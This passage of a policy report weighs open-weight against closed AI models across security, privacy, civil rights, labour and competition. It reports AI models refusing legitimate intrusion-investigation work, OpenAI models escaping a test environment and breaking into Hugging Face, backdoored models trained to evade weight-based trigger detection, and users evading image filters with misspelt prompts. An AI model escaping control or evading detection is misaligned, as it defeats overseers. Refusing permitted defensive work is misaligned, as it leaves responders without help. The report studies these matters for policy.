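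Researchers have had more success with backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model to appear only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that requires access to a model's files. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data and checks which ones act like triggers. An approximate trigger often activates the backdoor, so the search is easier than for a backdoor in ordinary software.

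The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a backdoor about Harry Potter left a trace in only 1 of 512 outputs of the kind the scanner relies on.

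Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, came closer to reading a model like code by searching its weights for triggers without running it. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed on eight models that had learned to evade it, although their weights still contained traces of the trigger. Even when the method succeeds, an investigator learns which word to try but not what the model will do in response. The software analogy holds fairly well for letting many people test a model, but poorly for letting them find faults by inspecting it.

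### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The argument about defenders assumes that attackers will get capable AI whatever developers do. If so, defenders need similarly capable models, including some they can adapt to their own systems and use on malicious code without a refusal. When more defenders have such models, they can find and repair more flaws, which benefits everyone who uses the software.

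Security specialists have long made a similar argument about their own tools. François and colleagues quote CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which described a general consensus that publishing such tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers, who can often get them anyway. But CISA wrote this in 2024, and most of the experience behind that consensus came from tools that need a skilled operator. A model that can find and exploit a flaw on its own doesn't need one, so the consensus may not apply to such models.

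Hugging Face needed an open model in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that the company first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate. They refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped it work out how the intrusion happened. Anthropic could meet this need by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, as it does with Mythos, but a company in an emergency may not have time to apply.

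In their letter, the companies argued that defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with much of the letter but thought broad access at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. Amodei was most worried about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. This worry is about future models, and Amodei offered no test results to support it. The companies did not compare in their letter how much defenders and attackers would gain from the same release. Anthropic sells closed models, while many of the letter's signatories sell or host open ones.

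That comparison depends partly on how long each side takes. Suppose both get a new model on the same day. Attackers need *A* days to prepare an attack, while defenders need *F* days to find the weakness and *R* days to get a remedy to everyone. People are then exposed for *F* + *R* − *A* days, if that number is positive. With invented values of 90 for *A*, 60 for *F* and 20 for *R*, the remedy reaches everyone ten days before the attack. Now suppose AI makes the attackers' preparation and the defenders' search ten times faster, but getting the remedy to everyone still takes 20 days. People are then exposed for 6 + 20 − 9 = 17 days. AI can therefore favour attackers even if it speeds up their preparation and the defenders' search equally, because people don't install the remedy any faster.

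For software, *R* can be short because one programmer can write a fix, and copying it to a million computers costs almost nothing. For a pandemic, *R* includes developing and testing a vaccine, manufacturing it and delivering it to billions of people. If that takes two years, finding a promising vaccine 54 days sooner makes little difference. Factories and stockpiles prepared in advance would help more, but publishing weights doesn't provide them.

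Evidence from 2026 suggests that *R* has become the main problem for software too. Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than people could patch them. The Firefox experiment showed that attackers can learn from a published fix, which shortens *A* and endangers anyone who is slow to update. Neither result measures how many days usually pass between finding a flaw and installing the fix, so they only roughly indicate whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

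Glasswing is also awkward evidence for open weights, because its partners used a closed model. Controlled access gave them a head start over attackers. Publishing the weights cannot provide that head start, but it does reach the many small organisations that were not invited to join. For hacking risks, a reasonable compromise is to give defenders early access to a model and publish it once they have repaired the worst flaws in their software. Delay helps much less with biological risks, for which there may be no quick repair, so filtering the training data is more promising there.

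### Depending on a few companies

If most hospitals, banks and government departments used models from two or three companies, a single break-in, faulty update or executive's decision could affect them all at once. An organisation with its own copy of the weights can keep working when a supplier fails and decline an update it doesn't trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists fewer single points of failure and a wider distribution of power among the safety benefits of open-weight models, alongside the risk that anybody can tamper with them. Brookings also warns that a handful of dominant companies could influence regulators and keep newcomers out.

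The US order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrates this dependence, because a single government decision cut off every customer. People who fear misuse see the same power to suspend a model as an advantage.

Spreading a dangerous capability also increases the number of people who might use it badly. Suppose one company has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe with its model. If 10,000 groups had the same model, each would need an average chance of about one in a million, 10,000 times lower than the company's, to keep the total near 1%.

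This calculation assumes that any one group could cause the catastrophe alone, which might be true of an engineered virus. The calculation is less useful for judging the risk that somebody will use AI to seize political power, because other groups with equally good models could resist. People who fear pandemics and people who fear tyranny can therefore agree on all the facts about a model and still reach opposite conclusions about releasing it.

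Open weights may also reduce dependence less than their supporters hope. Many companies can build on the same open model and inherit its faults. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers shared its political bias, often in a more extreme form. Developers can also keep their strongest models private. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will use superior AI for military dominance or repression, perhaps with a model it has trained in secret. Published weights spread abilities that the leading developers had some months earlier. They protect customers well when a supplier fails or cuts them off, but they offer only weak protection against a company or government whose private model is far ahead.

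## Privacy: running models locally and publishing personal data

Privacy is a reason both for and against openness. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model, such as a hospital summarising patient records, can keep confidential information to itself. But the model may contain personal details of people whose writing or records it was trained on, and published copies spread those details.

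### Where the patient records go

Suppose a program sends 40 pages of a patient's notes to a language model and gets back a one-page summary. The model can only work on readable text, so whoever runs the model has a readable copy of the notes on their machines, at least briefly.

With a closed service, the notes go to the developer or its cloud partner. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include the notes and the summary. According to its *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not normally store the text customers send through its API, but keeps it for 30 days when they use its most capable models, such as Fable 5.2. Neither company trains on this material without permission.

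An American hospital also needs a contract that meets the health privacy law HIPAA. Anthropic offers one, and its *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* confirms that the contract can cover the strongest models, with the 30-day storage. The contract excludes some functions, including the batch service that a hospital might use to summarise thousands of files overnight.

A court can override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to preserve logs it would normally have deleted. According to The Decoder, the order covered API customers who had no zero-retention agreement. If a hospital without such an agreement had sent patient notes through the API, OpenAI would have had to keep them. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* reports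 that OpenAI's duty to save new logs had ended by October, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. A further order required OpenAI to hand over 20 million randomly chosen ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that this sample left out API customers, so the hospital's notes would have stayed with OpenAI.

The hospital could instead rent an open-weight model from a cloud company. The model's developer then receives none of the notes, because the cloud company runs its own copy of the weights. But the notes are now on the cloud company's machines, its contract determines how long it may keep them, and a court can order it to disclose whatever it has stored. The hospital gains some bargaining power, because if it dislikes one cloud company's terms for GLM-5.3, it can rent the same model from another. Anthropic's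 30-day rule, by contrast, applies on other companies' clouds too, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

If the hospital hosts the model itself, the notes never have to leave its own network. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, listed this among the benefits of open models in 2024. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says it uses closed models for general analysis and drafting, and open-weight models when data cannot leave the environment, as with legally privileged material (*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026).

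| Arrangement | Who could see the notes | Who could keep a copy | Whom a court could order to disclose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The hospital, the developer and any cloud partner | The hospital, and the developer or cloud partner, often for 30 days | The hospital and any company that holds a copy |
| Open model rented from a cloud company | The hospital and the cloud company | The hospital, and the cloud company if its contract allows | The hospital, and the cloud company if it holds a copy |
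| Self-hosted model | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital |

Self-hosting doesn't fix the hospital's own security weaknesses. Curious employees can open files, and hackers already look for models left exposed online. The hospital also has to buy hardware, which may limit it to a smaller model. It would need to test that model carefully, since a summary that leaves out a drug allergy could harm a patient more than a 30-day log would.

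### What closed services can promise

Approved business customers can get zero data retention, under which the developer stores neither the prompt nor the answer once it has replied. This protected customers in 2025, when OpenAI told those with zero retention that the preservation order did not affect them because it had never stored their data. But that was one order in one case, and zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child abuse, so its staff might review some of the clinical photographs of children that a hospital sends.

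A provider's data retention terms can also change. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 in June 2026, arguing that the most sophisticated misuse shows up only across many sessions and accounts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, after businesses objected. But its offer of zero retention was an interim measure that it reserved the right to withdraw. OpenAI also reserves the right to end zero retention on particular models for particular customers, with written notice. If a hospital has already downloaded a model and runs it under a permissive licence, nobody can change the terms.

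Both companies have since designed systems that look for misuse over time without holding the customer's text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the text stays in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans the text for signs of serious misuse and alerts the customer's staff, without anyone at Anthropic needing to read it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system that sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

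These designs deal with stored text, but the developer's machines still process the notes when the hospital asks for a summary. Confidential computing addresses this with chips that keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, and remote attestation lets customers check which software is running before they send anything. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such techniques give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but also lists remaining difficulties with appeals, incidents and software updates. A cloud company could use the same techniques to protect a rented open model.

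The hospital could also remove names and addresses before sending the notes anywhere. OpenAI has published an open-weight model for this purpose, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing*. Even then, a patient with a rare disease in a small town may be easy to recognise.

A hospital with a capable security team protects patient data better by running the model itself, because it doesn't have to rely on another company's promises. A small clinic that rarely updates its computers may protect its patients better by using a closed service that commits to not storing their data.

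### What models memorise

Self-hosting protects patients whose notes the hospital gives to the model, but not people whose details were in the training data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured how often models repeat such details exactly. They searched the Pile, a public dataset of 383 billion tokens, for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. After checking 1,750 detections by hand, they were left with 483 genuine items. They then tested whether six sizes of Pythia, an open model trained on the Pile, would complete the original passages with the exact items.

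The largest version tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest version reproduced 19.6% of email addresses and 14.2% of IP addresses, but under 5% of phone numbers. These rates overstate the practical danger, because somebody who has the original passage will often already have the personal details.

Some of the matches may also be guesses. If a passage mentions Maria Jensen and the company she works for, a model can produce a likely email address that wasn't in its training data. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three other models in 32 languages. When they excluded cases in which the prompt revealed much of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero. But guessing can't explain the whole difference between the two studies,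 because their largest model reproduced only 1.08% of email addresses even before those cases were excluded. The choice of model and data must therefore matter a great deal.

The risk also varies from person to person. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that larger models memorised more, and that models memorised more about people with a larger web presence. A general-purpose model is therefore less likely to reveal an ordinary patient's details than a politician's.

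If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records, the model's weights could come to contain private patient data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines personal details that appear in the text a model receives during fine-tuning but not in the answers it learns to give. A model trained on pairs of notes and summaries might memorise a patient's name even if every summary left it out. The hospital would then have to guard the weights as carefully as the records, and should not publish them.

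### Deletion and European law

European data protection law lets people ask organisations to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. A developer that keeps its model private can block answers about someone and leave that person's data out of the next version. Neither step changes copies of weights that a developer has already published. Staufer points out that methods for removing facts from a model require someone to know which facts to remove, and it is hard to find out what a model has stored about one person.

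Other people may also have built new models from the published one. CNIL, the French data protection authority, warns in *Open source AI project* that these are likely to contain the same personal data. It has made a tool that traces which models on Hugging Face were built from which others, and CNIL's *AI* (2026) announced an improved version in August. The tool can help people find where their data may have gone, but it can't trace private copies.

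Whether these rights apply to a model depends on whether it is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, declined to give one answer for all models. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about people in its training set is insignificant, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions. Authorities must consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. They should also consider inaccurate details that a model has inferred statistically, so a developer cannot avoid the law simply by showing that those details were guesses.

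Publishing the weights makes this test harder to pass, because outsiders can then examine the model in ways that a hosted service would prevent. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* holds that if a model fails the test, people have rights over the model as well as the training data. CNIL accepts that applying these rights to a model is unusually difficult and wants realistic and proportionate solutions.

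CNIL does not oppose open release. According to LexBlog, it says openness increases transparency and allows peer review, but also raises the risks of misuse and poor security. The safeguards it recommends include licences that limit how people reuse a model. This advice is hard to reconcile with the Open Source AI Definition, which requires that people be free to use a system as they wish.

If a model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the organisation deploying it, in this case the hospital, to check that the developer did not process those data unlawfully. This includes looking at where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation. The check should be more detailed for riskier uses, which probably include a system for patient records. Downloading the weights does not exempt the hospital from this duty, and the weights alone reveal little about the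 data's source.

### Why publishing training data is different

The hospital needs only the weights to keep its records on its own computers. A public training dataset would help with the legal check and let people search it for their own details. It also makes privacy research easier. Subramani and colleagues chose Pythia largely because its training data are public.

But a public dataset exposes personal details more directly than a model does. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and 300,000 phone numbers, counting repeats. Anyone with a copy can search for them without using a model. Publishing weights protects the hospital's patients from outside companies, at some risk to people in the training data. Publishing the data as well exposes those people much more without further protecting the patients.

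Developers can reduce the conflict by removing personal details before training, as Subramani and colleagues strongly recommend, but this is difficult to do accurately. Their improved detector flagged nearly 1.3 million possible phone numbers without a country code, but they estimate that only about 278,000 were real. Deleting everything it flagged would remove more than three harmless strings for each real number. Simple filters also cannot detect when a description of an unusual illness identifies someone.

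It is better to let vetted auditors examine a medical dataset, and to tell individuals who ask whether they are in it, than to publish the dataset in full. Outsiders get less evidence this way, but patients never agreed to have their records made public for AI research. Even the Open Source AI Definition does not require patient records to be published.

### EPIC's refusal to choose

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, declined to take a side when NTIA asked for views on open models. EPIC (2024) saw deep privacy risks in most commercial training data and common security weaknesses in both open and closed systems. It also discussed differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that no one person's data affects the model much. This could make a model safer to publish, though more noise generally makes it less accurate.

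EPIC's main argument was about accountability. Closed models are harder for outsiders to assess than open ones, but it is easier to establish who is liable when they cause harm. EPIC concluded that NTIA's choice should depend at least partly on whether assessing models or establishing liability is the greater obstacle for regulators.

If patient notes leaked from a closed service, for example, the patients could bring claims against the hospital and the company that ran the model. If a self-hosted model revealed somebody's details from its training data, the original developer, whoever fine-tuned the model or the hospital might be to blame. EPIC's question is useful for a regulator, but it presents openness as a single choice. A law could reduce both problems by giving auditors access to closed models and assigning liability for open ones.

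In September 2024, EPIC also urged the US AI Safety Institute to reconsider its suggestion that a safeguard against misuse might be acceptable even if it reduced users' privacy. Anthropic's 30-day rule was a safeguard of this kind. The designs that replaced it for some customers support EPIC's objection, because they monitor for misuse while leaving the stored text under the customer's control.

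## Civil rights and worker voice: inspecting and contesting automated decisions

Privacy rules limit who can see people's data, but civil rights groups and trade unions are also concerned with how organisations use it, particularly when software helps decide who gets a job, a flat or a loan. People who are turned down often don't know that an algorithm was involved, so they can't check or challenge the decision. Civil rights groups and unions want more openness about such systems, but publishing a model's weights would give them only a small part of what they ask for.

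### What civil rights groups told NTIA

In March 2024, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 American organisations, responded to NTIA's request for views on open-weight models. It wrote jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for American Progress and the National Fair Housing Alliance. *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024) lists systems that were already harming people. Tenant-screening programs confused applicants with similarly named people who had criminal records or evictions. A widely used hospital algorithm referred Black patients for extra care less often than equally ill white patients. Some of the systems were basic statistical models, so rules about the weights of large language models would not have affected them.

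The coalition mainly wanted independent audits that would test each system for discrimination, under realistic conditions, before an organisation used it and regularly afterwards. Organisations would have to abandon a system if they could not reduce its risks to an acceptable level. They would also have to explain in plain language what the system was for, what data it relied on and what differences between groups they had measured. The coalition thought that published weights "can significantly aid transparency and explainability", especially alongside samples of the data, but it treated them as one aid among several.

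One of its examples shows why an auditor needs more than weights. The federal prison system uses PATTERN to predict whether a prisoner will commit another crime. Its designers trained the tool on data about rearrests and returns to custody, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. The weights would show how the tool turns a prisoner's history into a score, but an auditor would also have to know what the training records measured to see that the score measures the wrong thing.

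The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, defended published weights more strongly. CDT (2024) described a study of how language models respond to African American English. GPT-4 was more likely to suggest the death penalty for defendants whose statements were in that dialect than for those whose statements were in standard American English. The researchers could not run one of their tests on GPT-4 because it needed the probabilities of a long list of adjectives, and OpenAI's service revealed only the five most likely next tokens. With the weights, they could have calculated all the probabilities.

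But CDT argued that "fairness is not a model property". Two fair algorithms can combine into an unfair system, and a company that fine-tunes an unbiased model can introduce new bias. Some research had found no correlation between the bias measured in a base model and the bias of products built on it. CDT therefore expected more from enforcing civil rights laws against the organisations that use AI than from any measure aimed at the underlying model.

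In *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), the Open Source Initiative and 22 other organisations argued that open models make it easier to check whether AI systems comply with laws protecting civil rights, privacy, consumers and workers. The signatories included CDT, the National Fair Housing Alliance and two developers of open models, Ai2 and EleutherAI. The group opposed broad export controls on model weights and favoured enforcing specific laws against specific harms.

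NTIA later recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for now. In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, the ACLU's Cody Venzke (2024) welcomed this but wanted the government to prohibit particular uses, such as discriminatory hiring technology, when their harms can't be reduced enough.

None of these groups wanted the government to restrict published weights. Even so, a closed hiring tool that independent auditors test every year would meet more of the coalition's demands than an open-weight tool that nobody audits.

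### What they have said since 2025

CDT repeated its support for open models in March 2025, when it told the Trump administration that the evidence did not justify restrictions "at this time" and asked it to monitor the models' capabilities in case that changed (CDT, 2025). Mozilla, which had signed the joint letter in 2024, also signed the letter defending open weights that Microsoft published in July 2026, according to AI News (2026).

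Much of the recent campaigning concerns audits and liability instead. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) has 30 signatories, including CDT and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. They ask for mandatory bias tests, independent audits, notice when AI makes life-altering decisions, and a right for individuals to sue. The letter does not mention open weights, although four of the signatories had signed the joint letter of 2024.

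This doesn't mean the groups have turned against open weights. They had more urgent disputes with the Trump administration. The Leadership Conference (2025) condemned its executive order against state AI laws. According to the 2026 letter, the administration was also trying to end disparate impact liability, which lets people sue over a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Without it, a rejected applicant would have to prove that the employer or developer meant to discriminate.

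The groups say the public supports them. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) cites a poll in which 75% of respondents wanted companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that it does not discriminate. The Leadership Conference commissioned the poll, and a question that mentions discrimination may invite agreement. Publishing weights would not provide that proof, as a hiring example shows.

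### Auditing a hiring tool

Suppose an employer receives 600 applications from each of two groups of people, A and B. It uses a vendor's tool, built on an open-weight model, that scores CVs and selects everyone above a cutoff for interview. The tool also has a simple rule that rejects anybody with a gap of more than six months in their employment. It selects 300 people from group A and 180 from group B, which is 50% and 30%:

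selection ratio = 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

A rule of thumb in US employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A low ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, since the employer may be able to show that the job requires what the tool selects for. The number of applicants matters too. With ten people in each group, the same percentages would mean five selected against three, which could easily happen by chance, while with 600 in each group chance is a very unlikely explanation.

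An auditor who has the scoring model's weights can test it on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, calculate which words raise or lower a score, and look for signs that the model infers race or sex from other details. Even if the model passes all these tests and scores equally qualified people from both groups alike, the ratio is still 0.6 because of the six-month rule. In group A, 100 people have a long gap and 500 don't, while in group B the numbers are 300 and 300. The model selects 60% of those without a gap in both groups, which gives 300 people from A and 180 from B.

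The weights would not reveal this, because they don't contain the six-month rule, the cutoff or any information about who applied for the job. If the vendor fine-tuned an open model and kept its version private, the auditor would have only the original model's weights, not those of the model that scores the CVs.

The auditor could find the rule by testing the whole tool with invented applications that differ only in the length of an employment gap and seeing which ones it rejects. This also works on closed tools if the vendor allows it. CDT cites an open letter in which more than 300 researchers complained that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms to deter some kinds of testing. But invented applications can't show how many real applicants in each group have a long gap, so these tests don't give the ratio either.

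The employer's records show who applied, whom the tool selected and, if they are detailed enough, at which step it rejected the others. The auditor could use them to estimate what would happen without the rule. If the model also selected 60% of the people with gaps, the ratio would rise to 1. The records also have limits, because an employer may not know its applicants' race or disabilities, and people who were put off by an advertisement never appear in them.

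| Evidence | What the auditor learns in this example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the scoring model | The model treats equally qualified people in both groups alike | The six-month rule, the cutoff and the real applicants |
| Tests of the whole tool | A gap of more than six months leads to rejection | How many people in each group have such a gap |
| The employer's records | The ratio is 0.6, and the rule accounts for it | Why the model gave a particular CV a low score |

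Weights become more useful when the model itself causes the problem. If the model marked down CVs that mention a women's football club, for example, an auditor with the weights could find the cause faster and check more thoroughly whether a repair had worked. It makes sense to begin with the employer's records, which show whether there is a disparity, and to examine the weights if the tool's other parts can't explain it.

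### Notice, reasons and appeals

An audit of the whole tool does little for a rejected applicant who doesn't know the tool exists. The applicant depends on the deployer, the organisation using the model, to disclose the tool, explain the rejection and have a person reconsider it. Some American laws already require part of this. CDT notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain adverse decisions, whatever kind of model they use.

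Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. CDT says they reported 2,133 uses for 2024. It wanted agencies also to notify people affected by high-risk systems and offer them an appeal. CDT argued that people accused of a crime should learn when AI produced evidence or a lead against them. It was alarmed by reports that the Department of Government Efficiency was using AI to choose which staff and programmes to cut while telling the public very little. In comments to the government in 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another signatory of the 2024 joint letter, opposed letting "secret and untested algorithms" decide who keeps their job.

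Publishing weights would not meet these demands. If an agency dismissed someone based on an open-weight model's output, that person could download the model and still not know what question and records the agency had given it, or whether a manager had checked the output.

Employers can reasonably show a hiring tool's exact scoring formula only to auditors, since applicants might exploit it and it may be a vendor's trade secret. Those concerns are a poor reason not to tell an applicant that an employment gap led to the rejection, because the gap may be a mistake in the records or the result of an illness.

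### Abuses that openness makes harder to stop

People already use open models to make sexual deepfakes of real people, but CDT pointed out in 2024 that closed models produce them too. The fake images of Taylor Swift that spread widely on social networks early that year came from a Microsoft tool that ran on OpenAI's image generator. Users got past its filters by misspelling prompts. Microsoft then changed the filters, which the developer of an open model can't do for existing copies. CDT acknowledged this difference but doubted that restricting large open models would help much, because smaller, specialised models might do as much harm or more and would probably be impossible to stop.

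CDT suggested acting where people distribute harmful material, especially on social networks. That can limit how far an image spreads, but it doesn't protect someone whose former partner threatens to publish one. Laws against the abuse apply whichever model made the image, but the police still have to find the person responsible. A company that runs a closed service may have account records that help them, but when someone runs a model on their own computer, its developer has no such records.

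Openness has also helped to expose this kind of abuse. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION, a public dataset used to train both open and closed models. CDT points out that they could not have found it if the dataset had been secret. This supports opening training data, at least to auditors, more than it supports publishing weights.

Open weights could also lead to discriminatory tools for which no developer takes responsibility. Venzke warned that somebody could fine-tune an open model to discriminate against minority job seekers. An employer could also adapt a model and discriminate by accident, without the original developer knowing.

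In 2024 the coalition answered that employers, and the vendors that develop or fine-tune tools for them, should have the same auditing duties for open and closed tools. It wanted the duties of an open model's original developer to match that developer's more limited role. CDT added that large technology companies had often been unwilling or unable to deal with bias in their own products, so people should not count on closed developers to police their customers. These answers are stronger for hiring than for deepfakes, because an employer can be located, has a budget and keeps applications on file, while someone who makes sexual deepfakes may be anonymous.

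The 2026 letter calls for developers as well as deployers to be liable for disparate impact, but it does not explain how this would apply to a developer that gave its weights away and has never dealt with the employer. Full liability for every later use would discourage developers from publishing weights, but a complete exemption for open models would encourage vendors to call their products open, as the coalition warned in 2024.

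CDT also worried about many organisations relying on one closed system. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If five employers use different tools with this error rate, and the tools' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use the same tool in the same way, that chance rises to 20%. Open models reduce this danger only if employers choose different ones or adapt them differently.

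### What unions want from AI at work

When the AFL-CIO announced a set of AI principles in October 2025, it said it represented nearly 15 million workers in 63 unions. Its demands in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) overlap with those of civil rights groups, especially on discrimination and independent human judgement, but it also asks for power over decisions that employers usually make alone. Its main demands are notice of AI at work, a say in how employers design and use it, and some control over the data and tools.

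The AFL-CIO wants workers to know what data their employer collects about them and how it uses the data, and wants their consent to be required. It also wants workers to get understandable explanations and be able to appeal when AI influences their schedules, pay, discipline or dismissal. The principles describe surveillance systems that can alert managers when someone says "union", so secret monitoring would threaten organising as well as privacy. Monitoring was still a major grievance at the federation's convention in June 2026, where speakers attacked "bossware" and discriminatory algorithms, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*.

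Notice helps workers more when it comes early enough for them to change something. The union contract at ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, requires management to notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the contract also requires AI to support workers, not replace them. This rule could be hard to apply, since a tool that makes each person faster may support the workers who stay and still reduce the number of jobs.

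The AFL-CIO also wants unions to have a role in publicly funded AI research, so that workers take part before a product exists. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) asks for a voice at every stage of development and a part in deciding what the tools are meant to achieve. Taking part in development is more ambitious than bargaining over a finished product. It is also harder to secure, because most employers buy their AI from companies that have no contract with the employers' workers.

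Workers' legal rights vary a great deal. American employers must negotiate with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, but most American workers have no union. German law is stronger on surveillance. Where employees have elected a works council, the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that monitors their behaviour or performance.

American unions have also sought new laws, with mixed results. Mills Rodrigo (2025), in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*, reports that the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, twice persuaded California's legislature to pass a bill requiring a human driver in self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times.

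Demands for control are less developed. The AFL-CIO objects that employers collect and often sell data about their workers, and its consent rule would give workers some power to refuse. *AI for Public Good, Not Private Profit*, by the union UE, criticises companies for drawing resources from working people into profit-driven AI. The American Federation of Teachers has chosen to work with the industry. Mills Rodrigo reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are paying $23 million over five years for a programme that trains teachers to use AI. Training may help teachers argue about which products their schools buy, but it doesn't give them control over the products.

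### Whether open weights would help workers

No major American union appears to have taken a public position on open weights. The AFL-CIO's principles don't mention them, and neither does the letter it signed with civil rights groups in July 2026. Mills Rodrigo's survey of union positions covers bargaining, legislation, bias and job losses, but includes no union view on whether developers should publish their models.

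Open weights could help with some of the unions' demands. An employer that hosts its own model can keep workers' data in-house and decide when to change the model, so a contract could require the employer to consult the union before each new version. CDT's interviews with companies that build on AI models found that frequent changes to closed models made it harder to manage contracts with clients. A union that had agreed to one version of a closed model would face a similar problem if the supplier changed it. A union could also run an open model itself, for instance to search thousands of pages of contracts and grievances without sending members' names to a supplier.

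But the employer gains more control from open weights than its workers do. It can adapt a model to look for signs of organising in staff messages and run it where no supplier can see how it is being used. A closed supplier might forbid this in its terms and cut the employer off, but workers would be relying on the supplier to notice the monitoring and be willing to act. A contract or law that bans this kind of monitoring and lets workers' representatives inspect the system would protect them better, and they could enforce it whether the tool is open or closed.

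Unions may therefore have had little reason to take sides on open weights. The AFL-CIO's principles would guarantee a nurse the right to overrule a dangerous AI recommendation. To use that right, the nurse needs protection from retaliation, whether or not the weights of the hospital's model are public.

### Actors, writers and training data

Creative workers have a more direct interest in how developers build models, because their work may be in the training data. The AFL-CIO, whose affiliates include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, opposes training AI on creative works without explicit consent and payment. A rule requiring this would apply to both open and closed models, but if a developer broke it, a court could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

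Creators also have reason to want openness about data, because a screenwriter cannot ask for payment without knowing that a developer used the script. A searchable list of the works, with a right for auditors to check it against the real data, would suit creators better than publishing the whole dataset, which would also distribute the scripts for free. Developers that give their models away would find it harder to pay for licences than companies that sell access, so a strict consent rule could unintentionally reduce the number of open models.

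Contracts have so far restricted the use of AI more than its training. After the strikes of 2023, Mills Rodrigo reports, SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of actors, while the Writers Guild of America won rules on how studios may use AI on human-written material. These agreements bind the studios that signed them. SAG-AFTRA later reached a deal with the video app Sora to crack down on videos that use actors' likenesses. The union could make that deal because a company runs the app and can remove videos or block users. When somebody makes a fake performance with an open model at home, the union has no such company to negotiate with, and the actor has to rely on the law and on the platforms where the video appears.

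## Competition: what open weights do to prices and market power

Hospitals, employers and unions can bargain with an AI supplier only if they can switch to another. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the market could end up with a handful of sellers who charge what they like. Published weights reduce this risk because other companies can run a model or build on it without paying for the original training, though they still need a suitable licence, hardware and skilled staff.

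### How open weights create competition

A start-up that wants to sell a tool for lawyers can download a model, fine-tune it on contracts and compete with much larger companies. It needs people who can adapt and test the model, and a licence that allows commercial use. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) argues that equipment makers and software companies will not build a product on a model whose licence has conditions.

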